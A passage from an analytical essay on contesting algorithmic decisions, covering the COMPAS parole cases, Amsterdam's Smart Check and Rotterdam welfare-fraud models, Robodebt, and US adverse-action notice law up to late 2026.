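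The third method, Anchors, looks for a rule that settles the model's decision for similar people. In the German data, a small decision tree refused everyone with certain types of checking account and a loan longer than 31.5 months. A loan officer might think that good savings are reason enough to approve such a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues say that this conflict, too, proves only that there is an error somewhere among similar applicants.

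That part of their argument has a gap. If the officer's rule is correct and the applicant has good savings, the bank was wrong to refuse her, not just someone like her. Their counterexample avoids this case by using someone the rule doesn't cover. But the applicant would win because of the officer's rule, which she could have cited without an Anchor.

The applicant who asked for 1,344 also has a better case than they allow. A bank that relies on its model will normally stand by the approval of a loan of 1,382. If it also agrees that a larger loan is never easier to repay, it has to approve the smaller one or admit that its model approves people it shouldn't. This would not prove that he will repay, but it should make the bank review its decision. Huang and Grote ask only for evidence that should trigger a review, which they distinguish from evidence that should overturn the decision.

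Readable models can have odd jumps as well. *GAM Coach* (2023) describes a tool that suggests what people rejected by an additive model could change. One participant in its user study thought it must be a bug that asking for $13 more would bring approval. An analyst can check for such a jump in an additive model by looking at its curve for loan amount. In the German example, a bank could have used a better model. The deep tree classified about 68 percent of test cases correctly, while a tree with at most three questions classified about 73 percent correctly.

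### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three stronger grounds for challenging a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models disagree about the same person.

Suppose a bank could just as well have used any of 100 models, all built by the same process from the same data, with differences only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Sixty of them refuse an applicant and 40 accept her. If refusing her is epistemically correct, 40 models are wrong, and if lending is correct, 60 are wrong. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 40 percent chance of getting her case wrong. In general,

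chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the two shares

The smaller share can never be more than half, so the bound cannot show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. It also describes a model the bank has not yet drawn. Once the bank has refused her, the agreement of most of the other models supports the refusal, if anything. Disagreement among the models is a good reason for a person to examine the file, but a weak reason to reverse the decision. Agreement also proves little, since 100 models trained on the same skewed arrest records could all make the same mistake.

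A person who reads one model cannot tell what the others would have decided. Three of the ten rule lists from the CORELS searches on the Broward County data flagged a 24-year-old with two prior offences. If we treat the ten lists as equally good, the bound for him is 30 percent, but he could not learn this from the one list a court adopted. The institution has to run the comparison and tell him. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the institution should choose the models at random and without looking at his case, because otherwise it could pick models that happen to agree.

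### Wrong inputs

An applicant has a much stronger case if the bank recorded a fact about her wrongly. If the model approves her application once the error is corrected, a bank that trusts the model should, by its own standards, lend to her.

Long questionnaires are likely to contain errors. If each of *n* entries has a chance *e* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

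1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

Rudin's count of 130 entries for COMPAS is disputed, but if it is right and each entry independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent. The three-rule CORELS list uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences, so the chance is about 3 percent. Many errors would not change the decision, but a person with a readable model can work out which ones would.

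In *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), the lawyer Rebecca Wexler describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who could not see the formula behind his COMPAS score. At sixteen he had taken part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. But in July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

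An evaluator had answered yes to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" The weights were secret, so Rodríguez could not tell whether this answer mattered. He compared his form with those of other prisoners and found a man whose answers differed from his only on question 19. When staff changed another man's answer from yes to no, that man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

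Rodríguez complained, and in September a rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should be changed before his next hearing. Nobody changed it, even after he filed a formal grievance. In January 2017 he went back to the board with the same score, and this time it granted him parole.

With a published formula, he would have known at once how much question 19 counted, but the formula would not have made the staff correct the answer. Question 19 asks for an opinion, so the error also differed from the typing mistakes in Rudin's calculation. A readable model can show how much such an opinion counts, but it does not make the opinion more reliable.

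A lower score might not have freed Rodríguez in 2016 either. The Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined 168 New York hearings that ended in refusal, and in 85 percent of them the prisoner had a low COMPAS risk score for violence and arrest. The sample was not representative, but it shows that the board often refused people for other reasons. Those reasons can be hard to challenge too. According to New York Focus' *Demystifying the New York Parole Board's Murky Decisions* (2023), some decisions are only a paragraph long. Bolts' *Nobody Knows What That Means*, from the same investigation, reports that many repeat stock phrases, such as that release "is not compatible with the welfare of society", which the board had also told Rodríguez.

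The simplest way to find wrong inputs is to show people their records. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its figure for her debt-to-income ratio is out of date. If the bank told her that it would have approved her with a ratio below 40 percent, and she knew that hers was 35, she would discover the error. But the bank might instead tell her that a higher income would have been enough, which might not reveal the error. If it showed her the recorded ratio, she could find the error whichever explanation it chose. Such errors can be common. Medical Economics (2025) reports a study of health insurance claims in which about 40 percent of denials came from billing errors or processing mistakes.

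### Facts that the model leaves out

A correct record may still omit something important, such as a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact overruling evidence if taking it into account would change the epistemically correct decision. For example, a student flagged by software for cheating might produce early drafts and handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of extra facts will, on average, make no more mistakes than one who ignores them.

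The proof supports considering new evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that officials will weigh it well. Most of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm did worse than it would have done. Officials also have to allow for what applicants leave out, since applicants choose what to submit. Someone who mentions a new job may not mention that her hours will be cut in the spring.

A readable model shows the applicant that no feature covers her contract. A counterfactual can also help someone challenge a decision. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as high risk for chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have rated him as low risk if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which pattern to challenge, but he still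 needs enough medical knowledge to see why the pattern does not apply to him.

Some rules exclude such evidence. Under a Louisiana law, a risk score called TIGER prevents thousands of prisoners from getting early release. ProPublica reports that the score does not count their efforts to rehabilitate themselves and relies on factors they cannot change. A prisoner might understand his score perfectly and still be unable to use the best evidence in his favour.

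### Getting the right counterfactual

Counterfactuals are most powerful in cases of discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave out of their argument. If a bank would have approved the same applicant had she been white, she can demand a review on that basis alone. Huang and Grote argue that this holds even if a smaller change, such as a slightly higher income, would also have led to approval.

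In other cases, people need more than a counterfactual to overturn a decision. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was the subject of a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests that employers used to screen people for low-skill service jobs. Even if a better test result would have got him an interview, he would also have had to show that his illness had lowered his result but did not affect his work.

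A company that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can avoid the awkward ones. Testing one feature at a time can also miss discrimination, because changing an applicant's race or sex alone might not change the decision, while changing both would. Three forbidden features give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting applicants choose which inputs to change and rerun the model a limited number of times, because unlimited queries could let people reconstruct the model or infer private data. Case workers who know the model and the law would help them. Huang and Grote accept that this would be expensive. If the lender published a scoring system, an applicant could repeat the calculation as often as she liked. She could see whether race was a feature, but not whether her neighbourhood was a proxy for race.

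### Five barriers to a challenge

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five barriers that can stop a challenge:

1. Opacity: the person does not know the reason for the decision.
2. Explanation without evidence: she knows the stated reason but cannot check it.
3. Evidence without a forum: she has nowhere to appeal.
4. A forum without standards: reviewers can decide however they like.
5. Standards without remedies: she wins, but nobody corrects the decision.

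An explanation removes only the first obstacle. Rodríguez got past the first two by comparing forms, but staff then accepted his complaint without correcting the score. A published, readable model is more useful than most explanations because a person can use it to check the calculation and test the effect of changes. To show that the institution had treated them differently, that person would still need their own record and perhaps other people's.

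Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. In the disputes that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system won 101 and lost 8, while people without access won 1 and lost 10. Those with access won 92 to 94 percent of the time, whether they had received a detailed explanation, a partial one or none. All four people who had detailed explanations but no access to evidence lost.

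These figures are weak evidence that access causes success. Stewart acknowledges that people with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. The coding adds to this problem. When access was unclear, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such people already have a stronger case. One person did all the coding, and two of the paper's tables disagree slightly about how many people lost. The data also exclude people who never brought a challenge, so they cannot show whether an explanation helps people decide to bring one.

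### Who appeals, and who wins?

A lender could test this directly by randomly giving refused applicants either no reasons, its main reasons or the full calculation, and then counting the appeals and reversals. Existing research offers only indirect evidence about each step.

Good reasons could lead to fewer appeals but a higher share of successful ones, so more appeals would not necessarily be a good result. In group workshops for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one person said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal," while another pointed out that an explanation might show there was no reason to appeal.

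*Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) describes an experiment in which 800 people reacted to an algorithm's loan decision. The researchers measured participants' desire to contest the decision, their trust, and how fair they thought the decision was. But saying in a survey that you want to contest a decision is much easier than filing an appeal.

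Studies of real appeals come mostly from other fields, and they suggest that many people have reasons for not appealing that a better explanation of the decision would not remove. *Rationing by Inconvenience*, a survey of 1,340 American adults about health insurance denials, found that poorer people appealed less, as did people who underestimated how often appeals succeed. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey of people who had posts removed by online platforms, of whom 230 appealed and 245 did not. Some of those who did not appeal didn't know how to or expected no reply.

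Trust in the institution also affects whether people appeal. Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024), in *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, ran an experiment with homeowners in Indiana. Learning that an appeal would save more tax than they had thought encouraged non-minority homeowners to appeal, but not minority homeowners. Minority homeowners did respond to the chance of winning money in a lottery, which did not depend on the county treating them fairly. Holz and colleagues conclude that minority homeowners expected the county to discriminate against them.

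Even when a person appeals, the reviewer may not find an explanation persuasive. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, 2022) showed judges how a defendant's score on the Public Safety Assessment would change if some of the facts were different. Once the judges understood these counterfactuals, they ignored them, because they saw their job as deciding about the actual defendant. The judges were not hearing appeals, but a lawyer who relied on a counterfactual might get the same response. A mistake in the record should be harder to dismiss, because it concerns the actual defendant.

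Some challenges involving risk scores succeed. In 2021, New York's parole appeals unit reversed a parole refusal after a prisoner argued that the board had ignored his COMPAS score or departed from it, according to the New York State Board of Parole's *Administrative Appeal Decision* (2021). The same year, a state court granted another prisoner's petition that raised both COMPAS and the lack of detailed reasons. These two cases don't show how often such challenges succeed, but data from Fordham Law School's *Parole Information Project* could help researchers estimate that.

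### Feeling fairly treated

Many experiments measure whether people think a decision was fair, not whether they could overturn a wrong one. A polite, detailed explanation might satisfy an applicant whom a bank had refused by mistake, and so make her less likely to appeal.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested several styles of explanation in three experiments and concluded that there may be no best style. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, criticizes most such studies for examining explanations separately from the right to contest. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reviews one study that included this right. That study found that people considered a procedure fairer when they could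 contest its decisions, but it found no evidence that human oversight had the same effect.

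## What happened when fraud detection was automated, with and without readable models?

Governments have made serious mistakes with both black-box models and readable rules. Amsterdam chose a readable model to screen benefit applications and abandoned it after a three-month pilot. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic and raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Readable rules made some faults easier to find, but finding the others required data on outcomes, and agencies did not always fix faults once they were found.

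### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 cases are fraudulent, and that a detector catches 90 percent of the frauds while wrongly flagging only 1 percent of honest people. It flags 90 guilty people and 999 innocent ones, so about 92 percent of its alarms are false. If π is the share of cases that are fraudulent, *s* the share of frauds caught and *f* the false positive rate, then

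share of flagged people who are guilty = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

The same detector looks very different where fraud is more common:

| Fraudulent cases per 100,000 | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 92% |
| 3,000 | 2,700 | 970 | 26% |
| 21,000 | 18,900 | 790 | 4% |

The lower two rows use rates from Dutch cities. A council representing benefit recipients in Amsterdam put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3 percent, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that random checks in Rotterdam found that about 21 percent of recipients had broken some rule. An office can't learn such a rate from its ordinary investigations, because caseworkers pick people who look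 suspicious.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can ask for bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. From 2019, the city developed a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. The model would flag applications but not reject them. According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check whether a flag was justified, another would investigate and a third would decide.

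Smart Check was an EBM, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the model, over half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries.

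That difference changes what a score means. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities for the training cases, exactly half of which were worth investigating. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7 percent of real applicants are worth investigating, multiplying those odds by 0.07/0.93 gives odds of about 0.096, or a probability of about 9 percent. To flag only people with at least a 56 percent chance of needing an investigation, the city would have had to set the threshold near 0.94. These estimates are rough because 7 percent is the share that caseworkers flagged, not the true share of problem applications. But Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low.

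The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. How unfair it looked to non-Dutch applicants in general depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
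| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. If two groups really differ in how often they need investigating, an imperfect model can't treat them equally on every measure. But a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

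To correct the bias, the city gave more weight in the training data to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else. Nationality was not among the 15 features, so this reweighting could work only by changing the curves for features correlated with nationality. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown, and the city had not checked for that.

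The pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model's bias had reversed, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The number of investigations rose, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than when caseworkers chose whom to investigate. In late November, the official in charge of social affairs told the city council that he was stopping the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

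Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 men and 800 women applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 96 men and 117 women. Women would then be wrongly flagged 22 percent more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing. Stopping was still reasonable, because the model was built to reduce investigations and had failed to do so. But the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

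### What outsiders could see in Smart Check

The city disclosed the features and several versions of the model, and reporters used them to work out how the model would score a hypothetical applicant. The council of benefit recipients had already persuaded the city to drop some features, including age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end.

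As with the CORELS list for predicting reoffending, nobody could have found the bias by reading the model alone. To measure it, Lighthouse Reports needed results for each group, but European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records. The reporters therefore wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals. This took time, and the reporters had to rely on the city's figures. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test cases, and some of its new figures differed from its published ones by more than rounding could explain.

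Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality might leave the model unfair to a narrower group, such as migrant women. A readable model does not remove that problem, because an auditor still has to choose which groups to compare. The pilot also does not show that readability made Smart Check worse, because the city never tried a black box on the same applicants. A black box trained on the same 3,400 cases would have learned from the same labels.

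### Black boxes in Rotterdam and the childcare benefits affair

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a much more complicated model. It combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including language skills, gender and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. Each year, officials investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores.

According to the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 percent better at finding fraud than random selection. If random checks find a breach in 21 percent of cases, the model's checks would find one in about 32 percent, and around 680 of every 1,000 people investigated would have broken no rule. The training data help to explain why the model did so badly. Age was the most important input, and being young raised a person's score, but the data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about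 880 in a representative sample. The data also included people whom officials had investigated after anonymous tips or in campaigns aimed at particular groups.

Outsiders can test a black box quite thoroughly if they have access to it. Rotterdam gave Braun and his co-authors the model file, and they made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be in that group as people with strong Dutch. But Braun and his co-authors did not have the outcomes, so they could not tell whether women or people with poor Dutch were wrongly flagged more often. The Amsterdam data allowed that comparison for other groups.

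Rotterdam's audit office found in 2021 that welfare recipients could not properly see what part the algorithm had played in calling them for a re-examination (Rekenkamer Rotterdam, *gekleurde technologie*). The city suspended the model that year. An ethics commission later considered what a letter to such a person could say. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, compare a simple profile with Rotterdam's model. With the simple profile, the city can write that it selected someone for her age band and type of housing. With Rotterdam's model, it could say only how many of the model's decision trees had selected her on each ground. El Aazani and colleagues judged the second kind of reason too complicated to contest and advised cities to use simpler methods.

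Opacity therefore did harm in Rotterdam by making a bad selection hard to challenge, but the selection was bad because of the data and inputs. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that anyone who examined the model's categories could have identified the bias before the city used it. That seems right for language and gender, where a list of the inputs would have been enough.

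The Dutch childcare benefits affair did much greater damage. Over six years, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. A risk model helped select people for checks, and the Dutch data protection authority criticised its use of nationality. Many of the parents fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

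Accounts differ on how much the model mattered. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives an algorithm "a leading role", while Braun and colleagues, writing for the same newsroom, say the extent of its role remains unclear. The more cautious account fits the facts better, because the tax authority could demand a whole year's benefit back over a small error, and for years the courts upheld this. A readable model might have exposed the use of nationality sooner, but a parent picked at random would have faced the same demand.

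### Simple rules that were wrong

For more than two decades, Dutch municipalities could also use a readable model, the *fraudescorekaart*, a scorecard with factors such as education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that officials had used it on hundreds of thousands of people although nothing supported its choice of factors and weights. *Algoritmes getoetst*, a report by the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer), notes that simple algorithms can affect citizens as seriously as complex ones.

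Robodebt used a still simpler rule, which was not learned from past cases. It is therefore not evidence about interpretable machine learning, but it does show that a simple rule can still be wrong. According to the lawyers' magazine LSJ, the system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had declared each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

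An expert who reported to the official inquiry writes in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. Before Robodebt, the government had also matched tax and benefit records, but it had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure themselves. Those who failed could also face an automatic 10 percent penalty, according to an extract from the inquiry's report reposted by Self-Employed Australia. Some of the alleged overpayments dated back to the financial year 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so people might need payslips at least five years old.

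The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them (nearly A$2,000 each), as reported in The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*.

People could challenge their debts at a tribunal, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme was running. But each win cancelled only one person's debt and didn't end the use of income averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government track such rulings and publish the important ones.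 It also recommended plain-language explanations of automated decisions, a clear path to review, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms.

Those last proposals suggest that secrecy made matters worse. If the first letters had explained averaging, more people might have seen what was wrong. But an explanation alone would not have fixed the main causes of the harm, which were an unlawful rule and the requirement that recipients prove their innocence.

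On June 23, 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029* calls robodebt a "fiasco in public administration". In September, the government planned a law to exempt the compensation payments from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

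Michigan went further and accused people of fraud automatically. Its unemployment system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), looked for mismatches between claims and employers' records. It then sent claimants an online questionnaire, and those who missed the deadline could receive a fraud finding that no official had reviewed. The state falsely accused 40,000 people, according to the Pulitzer Center's article. A mismatch is a reasonable ground for asking a question. Michigan's worst fault was treating a failure to reply as proof of fraud, especially since people who had stopped claiming had little reason to check an old account.

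### Why payment fraud is different

A bank has a fraction of a second to approve or block a card payment, so nobody can read a model's reasons before the decision. A readable model is still useful to the analysts who check it beforehand and review its mistakes afterwards. It also need not be slower than a black box, since a computer can look up values on 15 curves at least as fast as it can run 500 trees.

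A false alarm on a card payment also usually does much less harm than one in a benefits office. A shopper whose bank blocks a payment can often confirm it by text message and try again. As with lending, the best threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. A case is worth flagging when the probability of fraud is above *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the cost of a false alarm and *b* is the loss from a missed fraud. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a wrongly blocked payment costs the customer and the bank $10 and a missed fraud costs $500. The bank should then block any payment with more than about a 2 percent chance of fraud. If a false accusation costs a benefit claimant $5,000 and a missed overpayment costs the state $2,000, the office should accuse someone only when the probability is above about 71 percent. A rate of false alarms that is tolerable at a checkout would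 therefore do great harm in a benefits office. When a bank freezes a whole account, however, a customer who can't pay the rent for three weeks is in a position much closer to the claimant's, and has as much need of a reason and a quick way to reply.

Opponents also adapt much faster. Criminals who find that a bank blocks large transfers to new recipients can send smaller ones the next day, but the bank may not learn of a fraud until a customer disputes the payment weeks later. A model that was accurate last month can therefore miss the newest frauds. This favours systems that analysts can change quickly, and a short rule or a single curve is easier to change safely than a large black box. *Patching the Blind Spots* proposes a compromise, which is to add readable rules to an existing detector.

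### Does publishing a model help fraudsters?

Banks and benefit offices often argue that they must keep their models secret because fraudsters would use the details to avoid detection. If a bank announced that it checks transfers above $500, thieves would send $499. The same reasoning underlies some legal exemptions for fraud detection.

Rudin replies that a model people can game was probably badly designed. In a well-designed credit model, applicants raise their scores by becoming better borrowers, for instance by paying bills on time. A lender loses nothing if applicants learn this and act on it.

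Her reply works well where a feature is hard to fake or where changing it does some good. A defendant who knows the rules still cannot erase his prior convictions. Her reply is much weaker for payment fraud, where many features are only signs of theft. A thief who splits one transfer into three changes the features but still steals the money. No redesign can entirely prevent this, because criminals will look for a way around any sign that is easy to change.

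Benefit fraud falls somewhere between the two. One of Smart Check's features was whether an applicant had received benefits before, which she can't easily change. She could lie about her assets, but she might do that without seeing the model, and the office can check her answer against bank records. Robodebt's averaging rule left almost nothing to game, so publishing it would mainly have helped honest people show that it was wrong.

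Secrecy also protects a model less than its defenders suggest. Card thieves can test a secret model with small purchases and see which go through, while an honest customer whose bank has blocked her once learns very little. An institution can also use a readable model without publishing it. A bank could let its own analysts and an outside auditor read every curve, tell a blocked customer which facts counted against her, and keep the exact thresholds private. El Aazani and colleagues also advise cities to rotate their risk profiles and keep checking some people at random. They propose this to stop a model from repeatedly flagging one group, but it would also help against gaming, because a fraudster who knew every weight in the model could still be picked for a random check.

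## What does the law require lenders, courts and public bodies to explain?

As of December 2026, American and European law both require lenders to give true reasons for a refusal, but neither requires them to use an interpretable model. A lender may therefore use a black box if it can work out why the model refused someone. French public bodies face a stricter rule that comes close to requiring interpretable models. A defendant in Wisconsin has much weaker protection, because the judge may consider a risk score whose formula is secret.

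### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. It hoped that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less, and that applicants would learn what to improve or find mistakes in their files. A refused applicant has a right to the specific reasons. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving her completed application to send her a statement of these reasons, called an adverse action notice, or to tell her that she can ask for one.

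Regulation B requires the lender to name the principal reasons, and the lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary advises against giving more than four reasons. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one just because the applicant might find it odd. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the applicant's was too short.

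The stated reason must also be the real one. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators, Trade Association Advise on Lending to Unauthorized Workers* describes a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with strong credit and a steady job because it doubted that the income would continue. The American Bankers Association argued that the refusal notice should not give "insufficient income" or "immigration status" unless that was the bank's real reason.

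With a scorecard, a lender can find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with those of a reference group. The commentary accepts various methods and describes two. The lender can compare her with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that higher points are better and the pass mark is 100:

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
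|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 24 | 4 | 35 | 15 |
| Card use | 12 | 26 | 14 | 24 | 12 |
| Length of credit history | 18 | 28 | 10 | 26 | 8 |
| Recent inquiries | 22 | 24 | 2 | 33 | 11 |
| Total | 72 | 102 | 30 | 118 | 46 |

If the lender gives two reasons, they are card use and length of credit history under the first comparison, and missed payments and card use under the second. Both notices would be true, and the commentary allows both methods. A notice with four reasons would cover every feature on this scorecard, but a lender using FICO's 23 features would still have to leave most of them out.

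An applicant who fixes the problems a lender gives as its reasons for refusal may still not get the loan. If she raised her points for card use and credit history to the averages for applicants who scored just above the pass mark, her total would be 96 points and the lender would refuse her again.

On a scorecard, these gaps equal Shapley values measured from the group's average, because the score is the sum of the factors' points. A black box has no separate points for each factor, so the lender has to estimate each factor's share with a method such as SHAP. A readable model therefore makes it easier to comply with Regulation B, but the regulation doesn't require one. It requires a faithful but very short explanation.

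If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also identify the company that supplied it (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The applicant can then ask for the report and dispute errors in it. These rights depend on where the lender got the information, so a rent history from another source may not have the same protection.

### Do the circulars on complex models still stand?

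The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars about complex models. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, Circular 2022-03 covered lenders that use complex algorithms in any aspect of their credit decisions. The bureau concluded that a lender can't use such an algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. In a footnote, the bureau warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders had to be able to check the approximation, which might not be possible with a less interpretable model. This may well have given lenders a reason to choose an interpretable one.

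In Circular 2023-03, the bureau added that a lender can't just tick the closest reason on the official sample form. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

Neither circular is still in effect. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. They were among 67 documents the bureau withdrew that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* reports that the decision is not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the bureau did not question the content of any of the documents.

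Lenders must still give specific reasons, and neither the Act nor Regulation B has an exception for complicated models. The right to specific reasons is in the Act itself, so only Congress can remove it. A court could reach the same conclusions as the circulars, but an applicant's lawyer can no longer cite the circulars as the bureau's current position. The bureau also amended Regulation B in April 2026. Cooley's *Federal Agencies Rescind Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* discusses what the amendments mean for lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups.

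### What bank regulators added in November 2026

On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a framework for its bank examiners in a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence*. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence, and the agency lists credit decisions and fraud detection among its uses.

The OCC (2026) explains in a footnote that the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, such as a language model that reads loan files. Examiners are to judge scorecards and boosted trees under separate model risk guidance from April 2026. When it issued that guidance, the OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

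Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no enforceable standards and leaves banks' legal duties unchanged. Banks may consider explainability when assessing the risk of an AI use, and the OCC acknowledges that opacity can make outcomes harder to explain. But the framework does not require banks to choose an interpretable model or to test whether their explanations are faithful.

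Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework does not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires something close to the first demand. The audits would add more, because an auditor who can run the model has ways to check the reasons in a notice.

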